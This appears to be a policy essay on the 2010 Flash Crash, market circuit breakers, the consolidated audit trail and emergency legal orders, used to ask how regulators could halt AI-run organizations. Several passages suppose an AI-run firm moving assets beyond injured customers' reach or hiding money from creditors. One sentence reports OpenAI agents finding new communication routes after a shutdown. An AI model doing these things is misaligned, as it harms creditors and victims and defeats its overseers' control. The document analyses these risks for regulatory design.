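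At 2:32 a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect itself against a fall in the shares it owned. It used a program that aimed to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, so the program sold faster when trading was heavier. In an earlier large sale, the same company had combined manual trading with programs that also took account of price and time, and it took more than five hours to sell the first 75,000 contracts. This time the program finished in about 20 minutes.

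High-frequency traders bought many of the first contracts the fund sold, but they do not keep large positions. After building a net holding of about 3,300 contracts, they sold about 2,000 between 2:41 and 2:44. In those minutes they traded nearly 140,000 contracts in total. The extra volume made the fund's program sell faster, although few buyers intended to hold the contracts. Other traders bought the cheap E-minis and sold the matching shares, which spread the fall to the stock market.

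The E-mini lost about 3% in four minutes. Then, between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, high-frequency traders traded more than 27,000 contracts, largely passing them back and forth, and their combined holdings rose by only about 200. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. Standing offers to buy were down to $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

At 2:45:28 a safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange automatically stopped E-mini trading for five seconds. Traders could still place and cancel orders, but no trade could go through until the exchange had found a new starting price by auction. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise.

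Many individual shares kept falling. Trading firms had set their programs to pause after extreme price moves, and their staff had to decide whether the prices were real and whether to resume trading. With so few buyers left, some shares sold for a penny, a price market makers quote only to meet their duty to quote some price at all times. Shares in the consulting company Accenture fell from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49 and were back at $39.51 by 2:50 (Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin, 2016, *The Flash Crash*).

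Most prices were back to normal by 3:00, and that evening the exchanges agreed to cancel the most extreme trades. The Dow, which had fallen by nearly 1,000 points, closed down 348. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that $1 trillion in market value had briefly disappeared.

### Arguments about the cause

The joint report attributed the crash to a large automated sale in a market already under stress. Press reports identified the seller as Waddell & Reed, a fund company in Kansas. Waddell had said in May that it was one of possibly 250 investors trading at the time, according to CNNMoney.

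But the program sold an unusually large amount, about 35,000 contracts between 2:32 and 2:45. In those 13 minutes, investors reducing their holdings sold about 30,000 more contracts than investors adding to theirs bought. If everyone else had traded the same way without the program, these sales and purchases would have roughly balanced.

Kirilenko and colleagues examined whether the fast traders had caused the fall. The 16 accounts traded in much the same way while prices fell as they had on the previous three days. Their combined position never went above about 4,000 contracts, so they could not have absorbed a sale of 75,000. In a 2014 draft, Kirilenko and colleagues concluded that high-frequency traders "did not cause the Flash Crash, but contributed to it". In the published summary, they say only that the traders' pattern did not change.

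These two statements are compatible because the same trading practice can be harmless on a calm day and damaging when buyers are scarce. Fast traders often take the last contracts available at a price just before the price moves. On the three days before the crash, they made 55% of the aggressive sales among the last 100 contracts before a price drop, compared with their usual share of 34%. According to the draft, this speeds up price changes slightly in a calm market but makes a fall worse when most orders are to sell.

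Part of the joint report's account is based on an early version of this paper, so the two are not independent and their agreement is weaker evidence than it might seem.

Themis Trading, a brokerage that criticizes high-frequency trading, puts more blame on the fast traders because their volume was partly what made the fund's program speed up. This account describes mostly the same chain of events but blames a different part of it. The program might have sold slowly if there had been no high-frequency traders, or if the fund had set it to take price into account.

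In 2015 American authorities accused Navinder Sarao, who traded from his parents' house in west London, of contributing to the crash by *spoofing*. A spoofer places large orders that he plans to cancel, so that other traders think the price is about to move. To test the accusation, Aldrich and colleagues rebuilt the E-mini's record of orders to the millisecond. They found unusually many orders to sell at prices well above the market, as the charges implied, but such orders had little or no effect on later prices. They think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash.

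Aldrich and colleagues also found that price reports for a large fund that tracks the S&P 500 were increasingly delayed from about the time the steep fall began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the late reports began to be labeled as delayed, and the recovery started immediately afterwards. Traders may have pulled out because they could not trust the data, then returned once they could. Aldrich and colleagues call this explanation preliminary, and the joint report did not list data delays as the main cause.

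If they are right, the five-second pause may have contributed less to the recovery. However, the exchange's owner, CME Group, told Congress that futures stopped falling when the pause began, while shares, which had no such safeguard, kept falling. CME had an interest in praising its own system, but the timing supports its account.

### How long the regulators took

| Date | Response | Time since the crash |
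|---|---|---|
| May 6, 2010 | A preset safeguard pauses E-mini trading | About 4.5 minutes after the steep fall began |
| May 18, 2010 | Preliminary joint report | 12 days |
| June 10, 2010 | The SEC approves the first halts for individual shares | 35 days |
| September 30, 2010 | Final joint report | 147 days |
| July 18, 2012 | The SEC orders a single record of share and option trading | 2.2 years |
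| April 2015 | American authorities announce charges against Sarao | 5 years |
| January 2020 | A judge sentences Sarao | 9.7 years |
| July 15, 2024 | The exchanges report that the record is complete | 14.2 years |

No official acted to stop the fall while it was happening. A program that can act every ten milliseconds could have acted about 27,000 times in the four and a half minutes when the E-mini fell fastest. An official who noticed the fall within a minute and took ten more minutes to decide would have intervened in a market that was already recovering. On this evidence, premise 3 is right about human decisions during a crash.

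After the crash, the agencies acted much faster than the legislatures and courts described in earlier sections. The new halts stopped trading in an S&P 500 share for five minutes if its price moved 10% within five minutes. About 30 of these shares had fallen that far that fast on May 6 (Gordon, 2010, *U.S. report finds one large trader triggered May 6 'flash crash'*). The SEC approved the halts 16 weeks before the agencies published their final explanation of the crash. It could act that early because a halt does not depend on knowing why prices are falling. Experts were still arguing about the cause six years later, so waiting for them to agree would have delayed the halts far too long.

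Sarao's case took the longest because the authorities had to identify one trader and prove his intent. He pleaded guilty to wire fraud and spoofing in November 2016. In January 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to the four months he had already spent in jail and a year of home confinement. The CFTC alleged that he kept spoofing until April 2015, so the delay in catching him probably cost other traders money for almost five years after the crash.

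That delay occurred even though the evidence existed in 2010. All E-mini trading takes place on one exchange, which kept a record of every order, including the cancelled ones, but investigators had not yet looked for the right pattern in those records. Aldrich and colleagues point out that the joint reports contained summary figures on orders but did not accurately show the imbalance that the authorities later blamed on Sarao.

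### The consolidated audit trail

For shares, by contrast, no single record existed. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the older sources. For decades the agency sent brokers questionnaires on blue paper, and in the late 1980s it moved them to an electronic system that people still call "blue sheets". Blue sheets list completed trades but not orders that never led to a trade, so they are of little use for catching spoofers. Other databases covered particular markets in different formats, and combining them was slow and error-prone.

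The SEC proposed a consolidated audit trail on May 26, 2010, less than three weeks after the crash, and adopted the rule in July 2012. Suppose an investor orders 1,000 shares, and a broker sends 600 to one exchange and 400 to another, then cancels the 400. Each firm reports its own part, and the audit trail links the reports so that an investigator can follow the whole order without requesting records from each firm.

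The SEC told the exchanges and FINRA, the brokers' self-regulatory body, to plan, build and run the system jointly. It approved their plan in November 2016. They hired Thesys, which fell about a year behind schedule, and in early 2019 they replaced it with a subsidiary of FINRA. Brokers began reporting in five phases from 2020, and the exchanges told the SEC in July 2024 that the system was complete.

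In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail to cost about $55.8 million a year to run, but the exchanges' first budget for 2025 came to more than $248 million. The main surprise was the amount of trading data. The plan was for about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion in 2024. On these figures, the cost per record was less than half of what the SEC had expected. The number of price quotes for options grew even faster, from a median of 8.8 billion a day in January 2017 to about 244 billion in March 2025. Fast firms do not pay the full cost of storing each quote they send, so their activity may drive up the bill for a regulator that records everything.

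Courts and the SEC then began to remove parts of the arrangement. In 2025, a federal appeals court threw out the order on who should pay for the system. The exchanges filed a revised funding model that September (SEC 2026), and the SEC issued its order on the new model the following March. Eight days later, the American Securities Association (ASA), which represents regional financial firms, went back to court. Another suit, in Texas, challenges the SEC's authority to make the exchanges build an audit trail.

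Meanwhile the SEC was reducing the system's data collection and budget. In February 2025, seven months after the system was completed, it told the exchanges they no longer had to collect the names, addresses and birth years of American investors. Further cost cuts followed in September, and the 2026 budget fell to about $156 million. In January 2026 the SEC permanently ended the collection of personal details and let the exchanges delete those they already had.

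In April 2026, the SEC asked the public whether to change or replace the audit trail and its related data sources. On November 20 it proposed to repeal the 2012 rule, run the system itself and pay for it with money from Congress (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Brokers and exchanges would keep reporting substantially the same data. The public has until January 25, 2027 to comment.

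The proposal also requires most clocks that firms use to time-stamp trades to be within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could therefore differ by up to 100 milliseconds, long enough for a signal to cross between Chicago and New Jersey more than 25 times. As a result, even a complete record would sometimes not show which firm acted first.

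### Privacy, cost and control

Industry groups have two main complaints. The first comes from SIFMA, which represents brokers and investment firms and objects to how the exchanges ran the system. SIFMA's *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT* blames flaws in funding and governance for "insular decision making" and large cost overruns. This complaint seems fair, because brokers had to help pay for a system whose budget the exchanges and FINRA approved. SIFMA (2026) supports the November proposal.

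The ASA objects more to the data itself. Its president called the audit trail "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" and warned of both government surveillance and foreign hackers. According to *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls* (Randall, 2026), a leak of SEC case files strengthened this argument. The ASA also welcomed the November proposal, which came after the SEC had removed the personal details.

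The SEC argues that the audit trail should be kept because no other source gives regulators information about orders across all the markets, which investigators use to look for spoofing and similar tricks. Investigators can still follow one customer's trades between brokers through an anonymous code, but they have to ask a broker who the customer is. SEC investigations take two years on average, so this extra step probably matters little. The firms that complain about the system's cost mostly want it to continue. Legis1 reports that Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe, among others, supported paying for it out of the federal budget.

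Public funding would end the dispute between exchanges and brokers over who pays, but a future Congress could then weaken the system by cutting its budget.

These disputes help explain why the audit trail took 170 months from the crash to completion. The SEC took about 26 of those months to propose and adopt the rule. Over the next 52, competing exchanges had to agree on a plan for a system that regulators would use to police them, and the SEC had to approve it. Nearly half of the 170 months therefore passed before anyone could start building. Some of the planning was technical, but an agency designing its own system would not have needed competing exchanges to agree on a plan.

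The other 92 months are harder to divide up. They include Thesys's failure, which was at least partly technical, and years of argument over personal data and money. FINRA was able to shut down its own older audit trail in September 2021, about 30 months after its subsidiary took over the work. If an experienced builder needed roughly 30 months for the core of the system, most of the 14 years was spent on other things. This estimate is rough because some parts of the audit trail came later and FINRA already knew how to run a similar database.

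The finished audit trail would still not contain the orders at the centre of the Flash Crash. PLANSPONSOR's *Trade Groups Push for Overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail* describes it as covering listed shares and options, but the fund and Sarao both sold futures.

### From exchanges to other AI-run firms

Trading programs already make decisions without a person approving each one, and AI-run organizations could get into similar trouble. The fund, the fast traders and the firms that switched off their programs each followed a policy that made some sense on its own, but together they drove some share prices down to a penny. A group of AI-run lenders could similarly drive down property prices if they all called in loans when prices fell, since each sale of a repossessed house would push prices down further. Punishing one lender afterwards would not help much if none had broken the law.

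The amount of data would also be a problem. A regulator that ordered AI-run firms to log every decision might find, as the SEC did, that the logs grew to ten times the planned size. It would do better to settle early who owns the records and who pays for them, because those questions delayed the SEC's audit trail at least as much as engineering did.

But exchanges are unusually easy to control. Every E-mini order passes through one exchange's computers, which can stop all trading at once and already record what each account does. The exchange needs federal approval to operate, and traders must accept its rules. The SEC spent 14 years on the audit trail, which suggests that dividing this control can cause long delays, even when one agency supervises all the bodies involved.

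Market prices could also recover by themselves, because nothing had happened to the companies whose shares fell. Accenture's business was worth about as much at 2:50 as at 2:46. But if an AI-run furniture retailer moves its brand and customer data out of the company that injured customers are suing, those assets will not return by themselves.

The retailer does have to use some central institutions. A payment service could hold up its cash, and Delaware could refuse to register its new company. But neither would normally see the contract that transfers the brand and customer data, which the two companies sign directly rather than through an exchange.

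## Automatic trading halts

Stock exchanges already have legal controls that work as fast as the firms they restrain. An *automatic halt* stops trading when a measured quantity crosses a preset limit, without anyone deciding at that moment. One such halt paused trading in E-mini futures for five seconds during the Flash Crash. American share trading now has automatic halts for the whole market and for individual stocks, and brokers must also have limits inside their own systems.

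### Halts for the whole market

American exchanges adopted market-wide halts, known as *circuit breakers*, in 1988, after the crash of October 1987. The current version measures how far the S&P 500 has fallen from the previous day's close. *Stock market circuit breakers*, a guide for investors, lists three limits. A fall of 7% stops all stock trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 13% stops it for another 15, but neither limit applies after 3:25 p.m. A fall of 20% at any time ends trading for the day.

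The exchanges and the SEC decided years in advance when trading should stop. A computer checks the index once a second, so a halt can begin almost as soon as the index crosses a limit.

Finding good limits for automatic trading halts took several attempts, according to the *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021). The 1988 limits were falls of 250 and 400 points in the Dow, which then meant 12% and 19%. The exchanges raised them to 350 and 550 points in early 1997, but share prices rose so quickly that a fall of only 4.5% that October reached the lower limit and stopped trading. When trading resumed half an hour later, the Dow kept falling until it reached the higher limit, which closed the market for the day.

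SEC staff concluded that the limits were far too low, and in 1998 the exchanges switched to halting trading after falls of 10%, 20% and 30%. The Dow later fell about 9% in the Flash Crash without triggering a halt, so the exchanges lowered the limits to today's levels. As an AI-run firm grew, a fixed dollar limit on its payments would become outdated in the same way.

### Limit up–limit down

Five weeks after the Flash Crash, the SEC approved trading halts for individual stocks. According to Moise (2023), these stopped trading in large stocks too often, sometimes because of a single erroneous trade, and the auctions that restarted trading worked poorly. From 2013 the exchanges replaced the halts with a system called limit up–limit down, which blocks trades at extreme prices instead of reacting to them afterwards.

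The LULD Plan, the exchanges' agreement on the system, sets a *reference price* for each stock, normally the average price of its trades over the previous five minutes. Nobody may trade the stock outside a band around that price. For most of the day, the band extends 5% above and below the reference price for large companies and 10% for smaller ones. Stocks priced at $3 or less have wider bands.

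Suppose a large company's stock has a reference price of $25 and a price band of $23.75 to $26.25. Bad news arrives, buyers withdraw, and the lowest offer to sell drops to $23.75. This puts the stock in a *limit state*. If buyers take all the shares on offer at $23.75 or the sellers cancel their offers within 15 seconds, trading continues. Otherwise the stock's main exchange declares a five-minute pause, which it can extend by another five minutes.

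The band follows the average price of recent trades, but it moves only when the reference price would change by at least 1%. If the average slips to $24.80, the band stays where it is, but a drop to $24.60 moves it to between $23.37 and $25.83. A stock that lost 30% steadily over a whole day would never reach its lower limit, because the band would fall with it. Limit up–limit down therefore restricts how fast a price can fall, while the market-wide halts respond to the total fall since the day before.

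If a 5% price band had been in place during the Flash Crash, Accenture's $40 shares could not have traded below about $38 until the reference price moved.

The LULD Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) counts 97,195 limit states that year and 10,763 pauses, or one pause for every nine limit states. In most cases, then, traders sorted out the price themselves within 15 seconds. The roughly 1,000 large companies in the top tier together averaged less than one pause a day. The committee, which represents the exchanges and FINRA, saw no need to adjust the bands. But these counts don't measure how much harm the system prevents. SEC staff who studied its first two phases found data suggesting no reduction in clearly erroneous trades.

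The newest price limits, which cover overnight trading, do not include an automatic pause. Major American exchanges scheduled their first overnight session for Sunday, December 6, 2026, mostly to serve overseas investors, according to ABC News' *US stock markets to launch overnight trading late Sunday* (2026). The SEC's *Joint Industry Plan; Order Granting Approval of the Twenty-Seventh Amendment* (2026) sets a 20% price band between 9 p.m. and 4 a.m., based on both the closing price and the last sale before 7:45 p.m. If a stock closed at $25 and its last sale before 7:45 p.m. was at $26, it could trade between $20 and $31.20 overnight.

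If a stock reaches the edge of its overnight band, trading continues inside the band unless the exchange decides to halt the stock. A halt lasts the rest of the night so that the stock reopens when more people are trading. An AI-run firm that tripped a limit at 3 a.m. might also have to wait until morning for someone able to restart it safely.

### Limits inside the firm and the Knight Capital failure

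An exchange can see that a price is falling fast, but it usually cannot tell whether a broker meant to send its orders. The SEC's *market access rule*, adopted in November 2010, therefore makes brokers check orders before sending them. A broker's systems must block orders that would take a customer or the firm over a preset credit or capital limit. They must also block orders that look like mistakes because of their price, size or duplication of earlier orders. The broker's chief executive must certify every year that these controls comply with the rule.

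A *kill switch* cancels a trading system's outstanding orders and can cut the system off from the market. Since 2018, European Union rules have required firms that trade by algorithm to have one.

Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of American share trading, had neither a working firm-wide limit nor a procedure for switching off its order router. According to the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a technician copying new software in late July 2012 missed one of the eight servers that sent Knight's orders to the market. That server still held code that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The new software reused a setting that had once switched on the old code. A change in 2005 had disconnected the counter that the old code used to detect when an order was complete.

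When the market opened on August 1, the eighth server received 212 customer orders and kept sending new orders to fill them long after it had bought or sold enough shares. In about 45 minutes, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. This left it with $3.5 billion of shares it did not want and another $3.15 billion that it had sold short. Closing these positions cost it more than $460 million.

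Exchange halts could not have prevented most of this because they respond to each stock's price. Knight dominated trading in 37 stocks whose prices moved by more than 10%, but its trading did not move the price that far in most of the 154 affected stocks. Halting all 154 would also have stopped everyone else from trading them because of one broker's mistake.

A limit inside the firm would have worked much better. The unwanted shares piled up in an account with a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected the limit to the system that sent orders. The positions grew by an average of about $2.5 million a second, and at that rate the account would have passed its limit in under a second.

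Knight relied on its staff to notice the problem. Its systems had sent employees 97 emails mentioning the error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed these messages as alerts and nobody acted on them. Senior staff saw the positions growing on a screen that did not display the limits. The technology team tried to fix the fault while the system was still trading. They removed the new software from the seven servers that were working properly, and those servers began running the old code as well.

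The market access rule had applied to Knight for about a year by then, and the firm had been breaking it all that time. Its chief executive had signed the yearly certificate, which said by mistake that Knight had "processes" to comply, rather than that its controls did comply. The SEC imposed a $12 million penalty in October 2013, more than 14 months after the event. A law can require a firm to install an automatic stop, but someone still has to check whether it works, and Knight's failure emerged in live trading before regulators found it.

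### Halts in 2015, 2016 and 2020

On the morning of August 24, 2015, the S&P 500 opened about 5% down, too small a fall for a market-wide halt. The trouble was in exchange-traded funds, which hold baskets of shares and trade like shares. Traders usually keep a fund's price close to the value of its basket by buying whichever is cheaper. That morning, safeguards at the New York Stock Exchange delayed the opening of many shares, so traders struggled to value the baskets.

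InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide* reports that volatility set off 1,278 trading halts on August 24, 2015. Of these, 1,058 were in 327 exchange-traded products, while 80% of such products had none. A large fund of Nasdaq shares also swung wildly even though the shares it held had opened on time, so missing share prices cannot explain all of the halts. Gerig and Murphy, in *The Determinants of ETF Trading Pauses on August 24th, 2015*, found that the pauses came from a burst of trading combined with a withdrawal of standing offers to buy and sell. But delayed openings probably made things worse, which suggests that stopping one part of a connected system can cut off information that other parts depend on.

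China introduced a market-wide circuit breaker in January 2016. A fall of 5% stopped trading for 15 minutes, and a fall of 7% ended it for the day. It halted trading on two of its first four days (Vereckey, *The dark side of stock market circuit breakers*). On January 7 the market closed for the day within half an hour of opening, and the authorities withdrew the breaker at once. *Unintended consequences of market-wide circuit breakers in China* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that the halts delayed the adjustment of prices and added to volatility. The two limits, like the American ones of 1997, were so close together that anyone still holding shares after the first halt had a strong reason to sell before the second.

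The American breaker fired four times in March 2020, as the Covid-19 pandemic spread.

| Date | Time of the 7% halt | Lowest point that day | Close |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 9 | 9:34:13 a.m. | −8.0% | −7.6% |
| March 12 | 9:35:44 a.m. | −9.6% | −9.5% |
| March 16 | 9:30:01 a.m. | −12.2% | −12.0% |
| March 18 | 12:56:17 p.m. | −9.8% | −5.2% |

The automatic halts worked. Each one stopped trading in more than 9,000 securities, and every S&P 500 stock was trading again within 15 minutes of the halt's end. The weak point was a manual step at the Chicago exchange that trades E-minis. The exchange had no automatic link to the stock market's halt, so its staff listened in on a conference call and stopped trading by hand about a minute late. Traders exchanged about 4,400 futures and options contracts in the meantime.

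It is harder to say whether the halts helped. The MWCB Working Group concluded that they calmed the market without causing harm, based mainly on smaller price swings after trading resumed. But the exchanges wrote that report with advice from large trading firms, and prices might have settled without the halts. *Do Market-Wide Circuit Breakers Calm the Markets or Panic Them?* addresses that possibility by comparing changes around the halts with those in a comparison group. The study found more volatility and wider gaps between buying and selling prices just after reopening, but also more trading, especially purchases of the stocks that had fallen most. Hui Chen, a finance professor at MIT, told Vereckey that the market had shown no obvious signs of dysfunction as it neared the limit and probably would have been fine without the halts.

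### Whether traders rush to sell before a halt

Chen's doubts come from research on the *magnet effect*, the idea that prices fall faster as they approach a limit because traders want to sell before trading stops. In *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers*, Chen, Petukhov and colleagues (2024) modeled a market with and without a breaker. Investors cannot sell during a halt, so they bear the risk of any news that arrives before trading resumes. As a halt becomes more likely, they want to hold fewer shares, and the price has to fall further to attract buyers, which makes a halt even more likely.

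They then tested the model on E-mini trades from 2013 to 2020. As the market moved closer to a limit, volatility rose at an accelerating rate, sharp falls became more likely and trading increased. This approach does not rely on the very few days when a breaker fired. But prices also swing more in falling markets without breakers, so it is hard to say how much of the pattern the limit causes.

The World Federation of Exchanges, the exchanges' trade group, found that traders tended to hold back from aggressive trading just before the March 2020 halts, the opposite of the magnet effect. The Working Group also rejected the effect, arguing that the index fell past 7% once trading resumed and then stopped short of 13%. That argument is weak because the effect concerns how fast prices approach a limit, not whether they stop there. Three of the four halts also came within six minutes of the opening,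 one of them after a single second, so traders had little time to rush. March 11 provides better evidence against the effect, since the index fell 6.07% that day and never reached the 7% limit.

The magnet effect is probably real when limits are tight and close together, as in China, and small when they are wide. Chen recommends setting limits in proportion to a market's normal volatility and looking for direct signs of disorder as well as falling prices. In the *Price Dynamics with Circuit Breakers* model, a halt that responds to volatility instead of price weakens the magnet effect. With more complicated triggers, though, traders may not know when to expect a halt. Winkelmann (2025) writes that simple rules are transparent but can keep prices from adjusting to real news.

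### Applying halts to an AI-run firm

Trading halts work because markets provide four things: a quantity that computers can measure continuously, a limit agreed in advance, a place where someone can stop the activity, and a stopped state that is reasonably safe. During a five-minute halt, for example, shareholders still own their shares. Many things that an AI-run firm might do quickly lack at least one of the four.

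| Act | Quantity | Limit | Place to stop it | Stopped state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mass payments | Money leaving per hour and per day | A share of the firm's cash | Its bank or a payment system | Money stays put, but bills go unpaid |
| Mass dismissals | Workers dismissed per month | A share of the workforce | Perhaps a payroll provider | Workers stay employed |
| New subsidiaries | Companies formed per owner | No obvious number | The company registry | The company does not exist yet |

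Automatic halts are best suited to payments. Suppose an AI-run bank holds $500 million, and a payment system blocks anything above $20 million an hour. If the bank tried to move all the money at once, the system would stop it after 4% had gone. But the bank could send out $19 million every hour and be empty in a little over a day. A second limit of $60 million a day would stop these payments in the fourth hour. American stock markets need two kinds of halt for much the same reason.

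A halt is less safe for payments than for share trading. A false alarm might make the firm miss its payroll or default on a loan. A magnet effect is also likely, because depositors who expect a bank to stop paying will try to withdraw first. Bongaerts, De Luca and Van Achter (2024), in *Circuit breakers and market runs*, compare price spirals in securities markets to the 2023 run on Silicon Valley Bank. Similarly, American money-market funds could block withdrawals once their easily sold assets fell below a preset level, and in March 2020 investors pulled out faster from funds that were close to it. In 2023 the SEC abolished the link between that level and the power to block withdrawals.

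Dismissals are easy to count, and stopping them keeps people in their jobs at the firm's expense, but it is hard to find a point at which to stop them. A firm can dismiss 5,000 people by email without asking anyone, and a payroll provider would learn of it only when the firm stopped their wages. A halt in the payroll system might keep the wages coming but would not withdraw the emails. But machine speed matters less here. If an official takes a week to review mass dismissals, the firm can usually rehire the workers or pay them for the week, so a fixed delay would work as well as an automatic halt.

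The registry is the obvious place to stop new subsidiaries, since a company does not exist until a registry accepts it. But Delaware does not ask who owns a new company, so it would have to start collecting that information before it could count companies per owner. The number of companies an owner forms is also a poor measure of harm. The furniture retailer that moved its brand out of reach of injured customers needed only one new company, while a property developer may lawfully form one for each of 50 buildings.

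### Proposals to stop AI agents

Most rules and proposals for stopping AI agents resemble kill switches more than automatic halts. The European Union's AI Act will require high-risk systems to have a stop button or similar procedure that brings them to "a halt in a safe state", but a person has to trigger it. Many business agents will not count as high-risk. A California bill would have required developers of the largest AI models to be able to shut them down completely. Critics objected that a developer cannot switch off copies that other people run, and legislators narrowed the duty to copies under the developer's control. The governor vetoed the bill in September 2024.

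Payment companies have come closer to an automatic halt. In 2025, Google announced a protocol in which a customer signs a digital record of what an agent may buy, including a maximum price. Visa and Mastercard are developing ways for customers to limit what agents spend with their cards. These limits apply before a purchase, without anyone watching. But they protect the customer from the agent, and an AI-run firm that wanted to hide money from its creditors would set its own limit high.

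A regulator could instead require banks to apply hourly and daily limits to any account that an AI agent controls. A firm could get around these limits by spreading its money over 50 accounts. To prevent this, banks would have to share information about who controls each account, and that kind of cooperation can take a long time, as it did with the consolidated audit trail. Agents may also find routes that nobody thought to limit, as OpenAI's did in July 2026 after the company shut down their first means of communication.

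Even if a limit wrongly stopped each firm only once in 10,000 hours, a system covering 100,000 firms would produce about ten false halts an hour. Each could delay payments to other firms and push some of them towards their own limits, much as delayed share prices disrupted funds in August 2015. Wider limits would reduce this risk but let more money leave before a halt.

Payments are harder to restart than share trading. After a trading pause, an exchange can hold an auction and let buyers and sellers set the price, without judging whether the fall was justified. A bank that has stopped an AI-run firm's payments has no equivalent to the auction, so an official or a judge would have to decide whether to release the money.

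## Emergency orders: injunctions, suspensions and asset freezes

Officials and judges can make urgent decisions within hours if the law already gives them the power. A federal judge in Dallas froze Stanford International Bank's assets as soon as the SEC sued in February 2009, although the final judgment took more than 15 years. Emergency orders like this one are the strongest evidence against premise 3, that legal institutions cannot respond to AI-run organizations in time.

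### Temporary court orders

*Interim relief* is a temporary court order that keeps things as they are until the judge decides the case. The fastest kind in US federal courts is a *temporary restraining order*. A judge can grant one without hearing the other side if a sworn statement shows that irreparable harm, meaning harm that money could not repair, would happen before the other side could respond. The applicant's lawyer must also explain what they did to notify the other side, or why notice should not be required. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by up to 14 more. The other side can ask the judge to lift it on two days' notice.

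A *preliminary injunction* can last until the end of the case, so the judge has to give the other side a chance to oppose it first. Under the Supreme Court's 2008 decision in *Winter*, the applicant must show that:

1. it will probably win the case
2. it will probably suffer irreparable harm without the order
3. the balance of hardship between the two sides favours the order
4. the order is in the public interest.

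The losing side can appeal an emergency order at once, which can cancel the time it saved. An appeals court suspended the July 2000 order against Napster two days after the judge issued it, and the network ran for almost another year.

### Freezing money before judgment

The customers suing the furniture retailer over its bunk beds would have trouble getting an injunction to stop it from moving its assets, because they want money for their injuries. In *Grupo Mexicano* (1999), the US Supreme Court held by five votes to four that a federal court cannot freeze a defendant's assets just to ensure it can pay damages later. Investors with $75 million of notes had sued a struggling Mexican toll-road builder that was handing its remaining assets to other creditors. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote that Congress had given federal courts the powers England's Court of Chancery had in 1789, and that court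 did not restrain a debtor until the creditor had won a judgment. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg warned in dissent that technology now let defendants send assets abroad almost instantly.

The limit has exceptions. The SEC can still freeze a fraudster's money because it asks the court to take back the profits of the fraud rather than award damages. Many states let a plaintiff seize property within the state before trial if the defendant is hiding assets, and federal courts can use those procedures. The retailer's customers could also argue that moving the brand was a fraud on creditors, but they would first have to find out about the move.

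English courts gave themselves the power that American federal courts lack. In the *Mareva* case of 1975, shipowners feared that a charterer that had stopped paying would move its money out of a London bank, and the Court of Appeal froze it. Parliament confirmed the power in 1981. A claimant now needs a good arguable case, which is easier to show than a probable win, and evidence of a real risk that the defendant will put its assets out of reach. A *worldwide freezing order* also covers assets abroad, though a foreign bank usually need not obey until a court in its country backs the order.

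Claimants normally apply for a freeze without telling the defendant, and a duty judge can hear them by telephone at night. They must disclose facts that hurt their own case and promise to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong. Both sides attend a second hearing, usually within about two weeks, where the judge decides whether to continue the freeze. The standard order lets a firm keep making payments in the ordinary course of business, so an AI-run firm that reorganizes itself every week might argue that moving its brand was ordinary business.

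Scalia thought that Congress, not the courts, should decide whether to create such a remedy. He also worried that creditors would race one another to freeze a struggling company's assets. Those are reasonable concerns, but as a result the bunk-bed customers would be better protected in London than in a federal court in Delaware.

### Powers that regulators use without a judge

Some agencies can act on their own authority and hear objections afterwards. The last row of the table comes from the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the state's rules for driverless cars.

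| Power | Who decides | What they must find | How long it lasts | Review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suspend trading in a security | SEC | The public interest and the protection of investors require it | Up to 10 business days | Petition to the SEC |
| Close a bank | State or federal bank regulator | The bank is insolvent or unsafe | Permanently, in practice | Lawsuit after the closure |
| Ground a type of aircraft | Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) | An unsafe condition needs immediate action | Until the FAA accepts a fix | Federal appeals court |
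| Order a food recall | Food and Drug Administration | The food could well cause serious illness or death, and the company will not recall it voluntarily | Until the agency lifts it | Hearing within two days |
| Restrict driverless cars | California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) | The cars pose an imminent hazard | Until the company fixes the problem | Hearing within 21 days of a request |

A trading suspension stops investors from trading a company's shares but lets the company continue operating. In March 2020 the SEC suspended trading in the shares of Zoom Technologies, a tiny company that investors had been confusing with the maker of the video-call app. By then the share price had risen more than tenfold since January.

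Closing a bank stops the bank itself, and California's bank regulator closed Silicon Valley Bank about a day after a run on it began in March 2023. The bank announced on the evening of Wednesday, March 8 that it had lost $1.8 billion on a sale of bonds and needed new capital. On Thursday depositors withdrew $42 billion, about a quarter of its deposits, and by close of business the bank was almost $1 billion short of cash. By Friday depositors had asked for another $100 billion. Regulators usually wait until the end of the business day to close a bank, but California's closed this one on Friday morning. On Sunday the federal government guaranteed all the deposits.

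The FAA was about as quick in January 2024. A panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 on a Friday evening, and the agency grounded 171 MAX 9s the next day. It had been slower in March 2019, after a 737 MAX 8 crashed in Ethiopia and killed 157 people. China grounded the type within about a day, and the European Union did so on the second day. The FAA knew of the crash as soon as Chinese regulators did, but it wanted more evidence and waited until the third day, when satellite data linked the crash to an earlier one in Indonesia.

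### Waymo on California's freeways

California's restriction of Waymo is the most relevant of these orders for an AI-run organization, because software makes Waymo's driving decisions. On November 5, 2026, three Waymo cars drove into a closed construction zone on a freeway near Burlingame, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). The next day, another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. On November 11, six days after the first incident, the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from all California freeways.

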